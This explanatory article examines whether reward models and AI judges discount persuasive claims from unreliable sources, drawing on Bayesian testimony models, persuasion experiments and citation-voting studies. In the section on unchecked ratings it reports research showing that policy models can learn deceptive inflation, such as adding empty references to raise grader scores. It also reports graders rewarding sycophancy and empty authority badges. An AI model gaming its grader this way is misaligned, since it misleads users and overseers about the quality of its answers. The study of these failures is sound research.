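# Do reward models and AI judges discount persuasive evidence from unreliable sources?

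## How reward models and AI judges come to weigh sources

A grader is a learned system that scores or ranks a language model's answers. Developers need graders because people cannot read the millions of answers a model writes during training, and because most requests, such as those for advice, an explanation or a summary of research, have no answer key that a simple program could use. Some graders are reward models, which are networks that developers train to output a number for an answer. Others are AI judges, which are general language models prompted or further trained to evaluate another model's answers.

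The scores have two main uses, and Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, survey both. In evaluation, they rank models or pick the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning they change the model that writes the answers, known as the policy model. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, describe how this works at the chip company NVIDIA. The policy model writes a group of answers to one request, the grader scores each, and the training program turns each score $r_i$ into an "advantage":

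$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely in future, and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose someone asks whether a certain supplement lowers blood pressure and gets four answers, all stating that it does, by about five points. Two cite a registered trial, meaning one whose investigators publicly filed their methods and outcome measure before it began. The other two cite a page from a company that sells the supplement. The pairs therefore differ in source reliability, which is how accurate a source's reports tend to be. In each pair, one answer is plain and the other has a confident tone and a tidy account of how the supplement works. This makes the second answer more persuasive, meaning more likely to convince a reader or grader, whether or not it is right. Persuasiveness is the only difference within a pair.

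If a grader gives 5 to both plain answers and 8 to both persuasive ones, the mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The advantages are then −1 for plain wording and +1 for persuasive wording, and an answer gains nothing by using the trial instead of the seller's page. If nothing else separates the answers, even a slight preference for persuasive wording, with scores of 5.0 and 5.1, produces almost exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

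### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model starts as an ordinary language model. Wang and colleagues took one with 72 billion parameters, put a linear layer on top of its last hidden layer so that it outputs a single number, and trained it on 82,000 pairs of answers, each with a preferred and a dispreferred member. The training fits a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,\,y^+)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,\,y^+)} + e^{r_\theta(x,\,y^-)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\theta(x,\,y^+) - r_\theta(x,\,y^-))}}$$

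Here $x$ is the request, $y^+$ the preferred answer, $y^-$ the other one, and $r_\theta$ the score, which depends on the network's adjustable weights $\theta$. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being preferred, a gap of one gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it 88%. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against interpreting the raw score as an absolute measure.

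So the formula is fitted to annotators' choices. If they picked the persuasive answer with the seller's page over the plain answer with the trial 73% of the time, the best-fitting score would put it one point higher, and blood pressure would not affect the score. A reward model can still learn to discount, which means giving a report less weight because its source is less reliable. But annotators would have to notice the sources and care about them, and the data would need enough pairs in which the better-sourced answer is not also the better-presented one. Otherwise "cites a trial" and "has neat headings" may explain the same choices equally well. Some pairs teach a model nothing about sources. For example, Wang and colleagues made part of their data by giving a strong model a slightly off-topic version of the request and using its reply as the losing answer.

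Presentation seems to affect the scores. The NVIDIA team compared reward models of four sizes and found that the smaller models' scores depended more on an answer's style than on its overall quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases involving length, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three.

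### AI judges and generative reward models

Li and colleagues write an AI judge as a function, $R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$, where the $C$s are the candidate answers and $R$ is a score for each, a ranking, or a selection. The judgment is pointwise with one candidate, pairwise with two, and listwise with more. The developer can change the judge's standard by rewriting the prompt, which a scalar reward model does not allow. For example, the developer could add "Prefer registered trials to sellers' pages", though whether this would have the intended effect would need to be tested.

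A generative reward model sits between the two. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that writes out its reasons or scoring criteria before it predicts a preference. In practice it is an AI judge whose verdicts are used in training, and developers have usually trained it to judge. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reads the conversation, the request and two answers, assesses the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify and has the policy model itself do the grading.

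One reason for the shift is that generative reward models generalized better than Bradley-Terry ones in several studies cited by *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). AI judges also did better on long reports full of citations. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 19 models tried to pick the better report in each of 160 pairs. The best AI judge was right in 92% of them and the best scalar reward model in 68%. Some of that gap may reflect preferences that AI judges share, since other AI judges produced the reference scores and human checkers only removed cases where they plainly disagreed with the scores.

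A model's verdict may not be based on the reasons it writes. Chen and colleagues argue that a model rewarded only for correct verdicts learns that length or formatting often predicts them, and then writes plausible criteria to match. A generative reward model could therefore praise an answer's "strong evidence" when it chose the answer for its headings.

### Rubric judges

A rubric judge scores an answer against a list of explicit criteria, and the combined result serves as the reward. As Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, put it, the model that scores each criterion acts as the reward model. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which applied the method to medicine and science, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each request and marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives a common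 way of combining the verdicts:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $a_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion.

A rubric for the supplement question might have three criteria: the answer gives the size of the effect (weight 3), names a source (weight 2), and mentions interactions with medicines (weight 1). All four answers meet the first two and miss the last, so each scores 5/6, or 0.83. If a fourth criterion, with weight 3, requires the claim to rest on a trial and not on a seller's material, the trial answers rise to 0.89 and the others fall to 0.56. Reliability therefore affects the score if the rubric's writer included a criterion for it. Even a reward with a separate term for citations may give that term a modest share. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with a reward that weights the rubric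 score at 0.5, format and citation quality at 0.2 each, and use of search at 0.1.

A rubric can also reward the wrong answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes a medical question about the chance of preventing an infection. The supplied excerpts reported no prevention trials and gave no figure for that chance, but the machine-written rubric gave more credit to an unsupported inference than to an answer that kept to the evidence. The choice of judge matters as well. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges and found that changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in the resulting scores.

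### What reaches the grader

None of these systems can discount a source that its input does not describe. The reward model in Wang and colleagues' setup receives only the question and the final answer. The rubric judge in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) receives the question, the answer and one criterion, and returns yes, part or no. Such a system has to use source credibility, meaning how reliable a source appears to a reader, in place of the source's actual reliability.

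Graders most often see a source as an inline reference that they cannot open. A journal's name or a shop's web address gives them some information, because a language model's training text contains many of both. But the grader cannot check whether the page exists or contains the claim. Sometimes the reference itself is missing. Liu and colleagues cut off the end of the few reports (under 1%) that were too long for the scalar reward models, reasoning that the end is mostly web addresses.

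An author or trust label ("written by a cardiologist", "low-credibility site") gives the grader somebody's assessment without the grounds for it. An honest label gives the grader what it needs to discount an unreliable source, but a label written by a seller is advertising, and the grader can't tell from the label alone which kind it has.

A grader with the retrieved document can check citation support, which is whether the document contains what the answer attributes to it. Leung and colleagues test whether each citation's link opens, whether the page is relevant to the claim, and whether the page supports the claim. In their example, the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum is linked to a calculus textbook. The page is relevant but defines the series as infinite, so the citation fails the third test. If an answer repeated a seller's promise of a five-point drop in blood pressure and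 linked to the seller's page, the citation would pass all three tests, but the grader would have confirmed only that the seller made the promise, not that it is true.

The remaining form is a record about the document, such as a trial registry entry, a retraction notice or a list of superseded standards and their replacements. It can supply facts that appear in neither the answer nor the document, such as a change the investigators made to their outcome measure halfway through the trial. But records have gaps, and a missing entry can look like evidence that the document has no problems.

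Some judges can use tools to check an answer, though not all of these tools help them assess sources. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, note that rubric judges often read only the answer, and they give their judge a tool for running code. The code can check properties computed from the answer's text, such as word counts and forbidden terms, but not whether a supplement seller is trustworthy. A judge with web search could find out more about the seller, and developers have begun to include source quality in reward models for search agents.

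### Three ways to fail

A grader that discounts unreliable sources would give the two trial answers similar scores, well above those of the two seller answers. It could still give the seller's page some weight, since sellers are sometimes right, and the size of the gap should depend on how often they are. It could also fairly add half a point for clarity with either source, or mark down the persuasive seller answer for being more confident than its source justifies. But it should not let persuasive wording make up for an unreliable source.

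The scores below are invented. They include scores for two variants of the plain seller answer, one with the reference removed and one with an unsupported "medically reviewed" badge on the seller's page.

| Grader | Plain, trial | Persuasive, trial | Plain, seller | Persuasive, seller | Plain, no reference | Plain, seller with badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
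| Ignores reliability | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Defers to any sign of authority | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Takes the look of sourcing for sourcing | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

A grader that ignores reliability gives the same score whatever the source is, so its scores depend on something else, here wording. A grader that defers to any sign of authority is harder to detect. On the original four answers, it looks the same as a grader that discounts unreliable sources, because the trial has both reliability and an impressive name. Only the empty badge distinguishes the two. A grader that mistakes the look of sourcing for sourcing responds to the presence of a reference, whichever reference it is. A source swap (changing the source and leaving the text as it was) therefore barely moves its score, while deleting the reference does. The term authority bias, a higher score for a credential or reference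 that adds no support, covers both of the last two errors. They require different experiments, though, and a study that only adds references to answers cannot show whether a grader would distinguish a good reference from a bad one.

AI judges can defer to a source even when they have evidence that it is wrong. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to catch answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. Given the texts of both standards and no record, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24. When the researchers added a line from an incomplete record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, it caught 1. When they labeled the same line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, Gemini caught most of them again, so it was responding to how authoritative the line appeared as well as to what it said.

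A badly sourced report can also do well on easy checks, such as whether its links open and its sources are relevant. In the report that Leung and colleagues built to test citation judges, 98.4% of the links opened and 79.3% of the sources were relevant, but only 18.4% supported the claim beside them. They kept that last figure low on purpose, so it is not an estimate for ordinary answers.

### Why studies of answering models are indirect evidence

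Much of the research on unreliable sources is about models that answer questions from evidence. Its results may not carry over to graders, because the tasks differ. An answering model sees the sources and chooses what to assert, while a grader receives a finished answer, often without the sources. A grader can err by rejecting a good answer as well as by passing a bad one, so Shah and colleagues also measure false alarms on correct answers.

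Skill at answering questions also doesn't guarantee skill at judging answers. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer questions across 21 tasks and judge other models' answers to the same questions. Better answerers were on the whole better judges, but the link was generally weak at the level of individual questions once the researchers controlled for whether the judged answer was correct. Every model also accepted more answers than were correct, by an average of between 11 and 22 percentage points. In DeepSeek's arrangement, then, a policy model that handles sources well when it writes may not do so when it grades.

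Evidence about language models applies less directly to scalar reward models, which write nothing and are trained in the final stage on choices. But reward models do inherit some traits from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Reward models might inherit a susceptibility to sellers' prose in the same way, but the study was about values and did not vary any sources.

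## How much a report from an unreliable source should count

A grader can give an unreliable source too little weight as well as too much, so a test of graders needs some idea of the right weight. To work out that weight, philosophers who study testimony have represented a reader's belief in a claim as a probability and used Bayes' rule to revise it when a report comes in.

### A model of an unreliable source

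*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two such models. In the simpler one, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, the reader does not know whether a source is reliable. With probability $r$, the source is reliable and always reports the truth. Otherwise, it asserts the claim with probability $a$, whether or not the claim is true.

Take the claim $H$ that a supplement lowers blood pressure, and a report $R$ that it does. If the claim is true, the report can come from a reliable source or from an unreliable one that happens to say so. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would make the report. So

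$$P(R \mid H) = r + (1-r)a, \qquad P(R \mid \neg H) = (1-r)a$$

Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the report favors the claim:

$$L = \frac{r + (1-r)a}{(1-r)a}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the reader's prior odds by $L$. Suppose the prior odds are even and $a = 0.5$, so that an unreliable source in effect tosses a coin. With $r = 0.8$ the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and belief in the claim rises from 0.50 to 0.90. With $r = 0.2$ the ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and belief rises only to 0.60. (A source with $r = 0.2$ is still right 60% of the time, because half of its guesses are correct.)

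The ratio never falls below 1, so in this model citing a poor source has, at worst, the same effect as citing none. The other model that Merdes and colleagues compare, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, also allows for sources that are wrong more often than right, and reports from those sources count against the claim.

The value of $a$ matters too, because the right discount depends on what the source says as well as on who it is. A company that sells the supplement will praise it almost regardless of the facts, so let $a = 0.95$ and keep $r = 0.2$. Its praise has a ratio of only 1.26 and raises belief from 0.50 to 0.56. But if the company admits that the supplement does nothing, the ratio is 6 against the claim, which lowers belief from 0.50 to 0.14.

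Real sources don't choose their reports by tossing a coin, but Merdes and colleagues defend the model as a minimal one that a reader can form about an unknown source. When evaluating graders, the direction and rough size of the effects matter more than the exact values.

### Copies and independent reports

Suppose three pages state that the supplement works, each with $r = 0.2$ and $a = 0.5$. If they are independent, meaning that each page's reliability and guesses are unrelated to the others', their ratios multiply to 1.5³, or about 3.4, and belief rises to 0.77. If two of the pages copied the third, belief should stay at 0.60, because the copies would have contained the same statement whether or not the claim was true. The original report is the evidence root of all three pages.

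Often the reader can't tell whether the two extra pages are copies or independent reports. If there is a 50% chance that they are copies, the three reports together have a probability of 0.408 if the claim is true and 0.232 if it is false, so belief comes to 0.64. That is much closer to 0.60, the result for copies, than to 0.77, the result for independent reports, because agreement is itself a sign of copying. Three unreliable pages written independently would often disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that plain repetition can sway language models, which this calculation does not justify.

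### When the source stops mattering

In the cases so far, the only evidence has been the source's word. Merdes and colleagues distinguish these from cases where a source passes evidence on, as when a doctor tells a patient what a blood test showed. A seller's page that describes a trial also passes evidence on.

Suppose the trial would find a drop in blood pressure with probability 0.9 if the supplement works and 0.1 if it does not. A reliable source relays the result faithfully, and an unreliable one announces a drop half the time whatever happened. Starting from even odds, a reader who hears of a drop should believe the claim to this degree:

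| How the reader learns of the result | Trial as described | Trial that is never wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From a source with $r = 0.2$ | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| From a source with $r = 0.8$ | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| By checking the trial directly | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Making the trial perfect raises belief by eight points when the more reliable source reports it, and by two when the less reliable one does. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) conclude in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that there is a limit to how much a partly reliable source can change belief, however strong the evidence it describes. Persuasive wording therefore should not make up for an unreliable source. A seller can describe a flawless trial of ten thousand patients as easily as a poor trial of twenty, so a reader who has only the seller's page should believe the claim about equally in either case.

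In the bottom row, the reader has checked the trial, so it no longer matters who pointed to it. This is most true of a sum or a proof, where the text contains everything needed to check it. With data, the source can still matter a little, because the seller may have shown only the one trial out of four that went well, and a table of results does not prove that the patients existed.

A grader that opens a cited page to check whether it supports a claim still has to rely on the page's account of the trial, so it does not belong in the bottom row.

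### Implausible claims and trust in the source

A report should also change the reader's opinion of its source. If the claim had probability $h$ beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the source is reliable, given its report, as

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid R) = \frac{hr}{hr + (1-r)a}$$

Suppose a fairly good source, with $r = 0.8$ and $a = 0.5$, asserts something the reader thought only 10% likely ($h = 0.1$). Belief in the claim rises to 0.50, and trust in the source falls from 0.80 to 0.44. Trust falls whenever $h$ is less than $a$, because an unreliable source would then have been more likely than a reliable one to make the report. A page's promise of a 40-point drop in blood pressure therefore also lowers trust in its other claims, including those about side effects.

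There is an exception when independent sources agree. In *Testimony*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) discuss "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which a less plausible report from several independent witnesses can earn more confidence than a more plausible one. For example, suppose an effect has 100 equally likely sizes and unreliable sources pick one at random, so that $h$ and $a$ are both 0.01. With $r = 0.2$, one report of a particular figure raises belief in it from 0.01 to 0.21, and a second independent report raises it to 0.87. With the same $r$, two independent reports of a claim with even odds would raise belief to only 0.69 if unreliable sources toss a coin. Two sources are unlikely to pick the same one of 100 figures by chance, but very likely to share it if one copied the other, so a grader that rewards exact agreement without checking for independence would make a large mistake.

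Judging sources by the plausibility of what they say is also partly circular, because a reader whose opinion is wrong will lose trust in an accurate source that disagrees. Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither of their models overcomes the difficulty of learning about the world and about a source's reliability from the same reports. The alternative is to use a track record, which compares a source's past reports with what turned out to be true. This avoids the circularity but requires known outcomes, which nobody has collected for most web pages.

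### Two norms for graders

The calculations suggest that a grader's score should depend on source labels, such as an author's credentials or a trust rating, when the grader cannot settle a claim from the text and documents it has. If it can settle the claim, the labels should not affect its judgment of correctness.

If an answer wrongly states that 17 times 24 is 418, a note that a mathematics professor wrote it should not raise its score. But if two answers give different figures for an obscure drug interaction, one from a hospital pharmacy and one from an anonymous forum, and the grader has no other information about the interaction, it should favor the pharmacy's figure. A grader that always ignored the source would handle the arithmetic correctly but fail on the drug question, and a test containing only arithmetic would make it look unbiased.

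A grader that can't follow a proof is in the same position as a reader who hasn't seen it, and relying on the writer's credentials may be the best it can do. So a test of whether a grader wrongly defers to a label describing the source should establish that the grader can judge the answer without the label.

A label is also a report, and it can be more or less reliable. Suppose that well-sourced answers always carry a "medically reviewed" badge and badly sourced ones carry it nine times in ten. The badge then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it is only weak evidence that an answer is well sourced. If the policy model can write the badge and the grader rewards it, training will push the ratio toward 1. This doesn't happen when the evaluator attaches the label, because the policy model can't write it.

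Neither norm turns a belief directly into a score for an answer, since an answer can use a weak source honestly. The Brier score is one way to compare answers that state different levels of confidence. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. If the evidence justifies a belief of 0.60, an answer that states 60% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and one that states 90% has 0.33. "One seller reports a drop of about five points" can therefore be a better answer than "It lowers blood pressure by five points", even though both rely on the same page.

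### Is there a right ranking of sources?

Schuster and colleagues, who measured which sources language models prefer, don't say which ones models should prefer, because they hold that no perfect ranking exists apart from context. This matters for graders asked to respond to source labels, since the task may seem to require such a ranking. Schuster and colleagues think institutions are generally worth trusting, but that industries can capture and lobby them, and that members of marginalized groups can be more credible than an institution on matters where it fails to listen to them. They also cite a 1951 experiment by Hovland and Weiss, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, in which American students trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer far more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that newspapers outrank individuals would have put the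 two in the wrong order on the subject of atomic submarines.

The objection defeats a fixed ranking of sources, but the norms do not depend on one. In the model, $r$ and $a$ describe a source on a particular kind of claim. A supplement company may be an excellent source on the price of its capsules, a fair one on their ingredients and a poor one on their benefits. The norms concern how a score should change when $r$ changes. A test can set $r$ by stating a track record, such as 90 confirmed reports out of 100 for one laboratory and 55 out of 100 for another. A grader that has no other information and ignores this difference is making an error, however one ranks sources in general.

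Outside such tests, the objection still partly holds. The model gives the weight a report should get for a given $r$, but somebody has to estimate $r$ for real sources. People will disagree about those estimates, and if a developer trains a grader on bad ones, the grader will repeat the errors in every answer it scores.

### What unchecked ratings teach a reward model

Most preference data records only choices between answers, with no estimate of reliability. Suppose that raters read the answers but never open the sources. Let $v(y)$ be how good answer $y$ looks to them, and suppose their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with $v$ as the score. A reward model with enough data and capacity will then learn $v(y)$ plus a constant. How well the sources support an answer affects its score only through how good the answer looks to raters. Two answers that look equally good will get equal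 scores, even if one cites a sound trial and the other a trial that never took place.

Raters who recognize a journal's name can still teach the reward model something about source credibility. In ordinary answers, apparent support may also accompany actual support often enough to make $v$ a decent guide. But in reinforcement learning, the policy model can raise $v$ by adding references that support nothing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) treats the general case, in which human evaluators observe only part of what an AI system did. It proves that training on their feedback favors policies that maximize how good things "look to the human", and that such policies show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes its results look better than they are, for example by adding an empty reference. In overjustification, it gives up some real quality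 to make a good impression, for example by burying a simple correct answer under unnecessary citations.

A few careful raters may not be enough to fix this. In the earlier example, a persuasive seller answer beats a plain trial answer 73% of the time, which gives it a lead of one point. Suppose that result comes from raters who don't check, and that raters who do check choose the trial answer 90% of the time. If one in ten raters checks, the seller's answer still wins 67% of the comparisons and leads by 0.7 points. About 37% of raters would have to check for the two answers to tie. The reward model can't give the careful raters more weight, because its data doesn't record who checked.

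### How people weigh source and argument

Decades of experiments show that people only partly satisfy the two norms, and raters bring their ordinary habits to the task. Criticism of a grader for falling short of the norms should therefore acknowledge that the people whose ratings trained it fall short too.

People discount persuasive writing from sources they distrust, at least at first. Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students articles on four controversies, attributing the same text to a trusted source for some readers and a distrusted one for others. In the main analysis, of 61 students, opinion moved toward the article in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6% when it was distrusted. Students got 84% of the factual quiz questions right with a trusted source and 82% with a distrusted one, so they had evidently read the articles they were discounting. After four weeks the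 discount had disappeared, and the net shift from the original opinion was about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones, a pattern known as the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss favor the explanation that people came to recall the content without spontaneously connecting it to the source.

Whether people attend to the source or the argument depends partly on how much they care. According to the elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory of persuasion, people think arguments through when they have the motivation and ability to do so, and otherwise rely more on cues such as the speaker's expertise. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a proposal for a compulsory final exam, to begin either the next year or in ten years' time.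 The arguments were strong or weak, and the supposed author was either a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a high school class. These are the students' average attitudes, in standard deviations:

| Exam begins | Strong, commission | Strong, school class | Weak, commission | Weak, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

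Students who might have to take the exam were influenced mainly by the arguments and very little by the source. The other students were influenced more by the source than by the arguments. A paid rater comparing answers to a stranger's question is probably more like the second group.

The arguments were called "strong" because they had drawn favorable thoughts from students in a pretest. No one had established that they were sound, so the top row may not show the good practice it appears to. The arguments also changed what students thought of the author, whose qualifications they rated 7.6 out of 11 on average after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. The stated credential made a smaller difference, 6.8 against 5.7. A Bayesian reader may infer competence from a good argument, but a writer who can produce good-sounding arguments on demand can exploit that inference.

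People can pay attention to a message's content without evaluating it carefully. Chaiken (1980) found that involved readers were slightly more persuaded by five arguments from a dislikable speaker than by one from a likable speaker, while uninvolved readers were more persuaded by the likable speaker's single argument. Petty and colleagues object that readers can count arguments without weighing them, so the number of arguments may itself have persuaded the involved readers. A rater who sees twelve references could likewise be influenced by how many there are. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) reports that a source's credibility also partly determined whether people's thoughts about a message were favorable when the task was important and the message ambiguous.

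People can also discount too much. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 99 people to rate how convincing they found claims, such as the claim that drinking plenty is good for a cough, before and after learning who had made them. Reliable sources raised the ratings by about 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Unreliable sources lowered them by 0.7 points, and by 1.7 in a replication, as though their support were evidence against a claim. Lowering the rating is right if the source tends to be wrong, but too harsh if it merely guesses. Collins and colleagues also found that surprising claims lowered trust in the source by 1.1 points, but their replication of that result was inconclusive.

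The experiments by Hahn and colleagues come closest to testing how people combine source and evidence. The researchers told 97 school students that either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects from a drug, and that the report came from either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Students found the argument more convincing with the better source and with more evidence, and the extra evidence made more difference when the source was good, as the Bayesian model predicts.

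In their other experiment, 120 undergraduates read one of three arguments for an energy drink, from either a consumer watchdog or a junk email. The source made a clear difference when the argument consisted of testimonials, but no significant difference when it cited percentages and "independent scientific tests". Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with their account, and with 20 people in each group they could have missed a moderate effect. But the readers could not check those tests, and the sender of a junk email can invent a percentage as easily as a testimonial, so on the calculation above the source should still have mattered a good deal.

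## What human and AI choices between cited answers reveal

In those experiments, the researchers told students whether a claim came from a watchdog or a junk email. People who compare AI answers see citations and decide for themselves how closely to examine them. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to discount unreliable sources only if those choices reflect how reliable the sources are.

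Researchers have looked for such patterns with regressions, which estimate how much more often an answer wins when it has, say, more citations than its rival. The usual method extends the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_k z_k), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the general strengths of the models that wrote the two answers. Each $z$ is the normalized difference between the answers on one feature, such as length, and its coefficient $\gamma$ is that feature's weight. If the models are equally strong, an answer that leads by one unit on the feature wins 55% of the time when $\gamma$ is 0.2 and 57% when $\gamma$ is 0.3.

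### Votes from the public

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to votes from a website where anyone could put a question to two anonymous AI models with web search and pick the better answer. In seven weeks, 11,650 users in 136 countries held about 24,000 conversations and cast about 12,000 votes. Users tended to choose longer answers (a coefficient of 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). When three experts judged 100 of the pairs, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, so the votes were not random.

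To find out whether users cared what the citations contained, the researchers examined about 780 conversations more closely. They downloaded over 20,000 cited documents and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims, each paired with the page cited for it. Gemini then labeled each page as supporting, contradicting, or irrelevant to the claim, and human experts checked some of its work. The researchers added the number of each label in every answer to the regression.

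Irrelevant citations were associated with almost the same advantage as citations that supported their claims, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, which could mean that users didn't notice them or that there were too few to detect an effect.

Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may sway users. Some of the irrelevant citations they inspected were to pages on a related subject, or accompanied claims that differed subtly from the page, and a user would have had to read the page to notice. But an answer that makes more claims will usually have more citations, both relevant and irrelevant, so part of the advantage of having more citations may come from saying more. Under either explanation, training a reward model on these votes would do little to make it treat relevant and irrelevant citations differently.

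### Votes from researchers

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a different result using a similar website for questions about scientific literature. They recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and trained them for an hour. The site also accepts votes from other users, and the data contains 20,832 votes in all. When a second expert from a similar field judged a sample of the recruits' pairs, the two experts agreed 82% of the time.

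OpenAI's o4-mini labeled the citations in a sample of 3,000 votes. These are the coefficients from the two sites:

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | counted with irrelevant |

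In SciArena's votes between equally strong models, scoring one unit higher than the rival answer on bad citations lowers an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 46%. The number of citations has little effect. A reward model trained on these votes might learn to prefer citations that support their claims.

Expertise is the obvious explanation. A researcher may already know the cited paper, or know the field well enough to notice when a claim attributed to it is odd. Caring about the topic explains less, because people on both sites can vote on answers to their own questions.

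However, the sites differ in more than their voters. On SciArena, both models receive the same 30 excerpts from papers and abstracts, and the site strips out formatting such as bold text and bullet points. Search Arena's models find their own pages anywhere on the web. Zhao and colleagues also grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so their negative coefficient could come mostly from contradictions. Isolating the effect of expertise would require showing both groups of voters the same answers.

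SciArena also provides little evidence about unreliable sources, because its models draw on a scholarly database. Its voters preferred answers that described papers correctly, but they rarely, if ever, had to choose between an answer citing a paper and one citing a seller's page.

### Separating the number of citations from their spread

An answer can cite ten papers once each or one paper ten times. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) separated these cases and compared people's choices with those of AI judges. After a wide search, they found only two suitable datasets of answer pairs with citations and a clear human winner. SciArena had 12,249 such pairs. The other dataset had 169 and came from *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), in which 31 PhD-level annotators from eight fields compared two models' answers to research questions.

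Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects model:

$$\text{logit}\,P(y = 1 \mid u) = X\beta + Zu, \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, G)$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The outcome $y$ is 1 if answer A wins. $X$ contains the differences between the two answers on each feature, and $\beta$ contains the average effects of those features, known as fixed effects. $Z$ records which groups a pair belongs to, such as the models that wrote the answers and the subject of the question. The random effects $u$ adjust for those groups.

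The simpler regression gives each AI model one overall strength. For the SciArena votes, the mixed-effects regression also adjusts each AI model's strength for the kind of question, and the effect of citations for the subject. Without these adjustments, if an AI model that is good at engineering questions also cited many papers on them, the regression might attribute its wins to the citations. Some groups contain few votes, so the researchers assumed that the adjustments come from a normal distribution, which pulls poorly measured ones toward zero. As a check, they ranked the AI models by their estimated adjustments, and the ranking correlated at 0.92 with SciArena's own leaderboard.

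Hou and colleagues call the spread of an answer's citations its diversity, and they measure it with Shannon entropy, a formula from information theory. If source $j$ receives a share $s_j$ of the citations, the diversity is

$$D = -\sum_j s_j \log_2 s_j$$

with the sum running over every source that the answer cites. Ten citations spread evenly over five papers have a diversity of 2.3. If eight of the ten go to one paper and one each to two others, the diversity is 0.9. The measure takes no account of whether sources are independent. Three pages cited once each score 1.6 whether they report three separate trials or all copy the same seller.

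The researchers also measured the average age of the citations on SciArena. In ResearchQA, where answers use numbered citations and a reference list, they counted mismatches, which were either numbers missing from the list or list entries not cited in the text. They controlled for length and for how much content each answer had that the other lacked.

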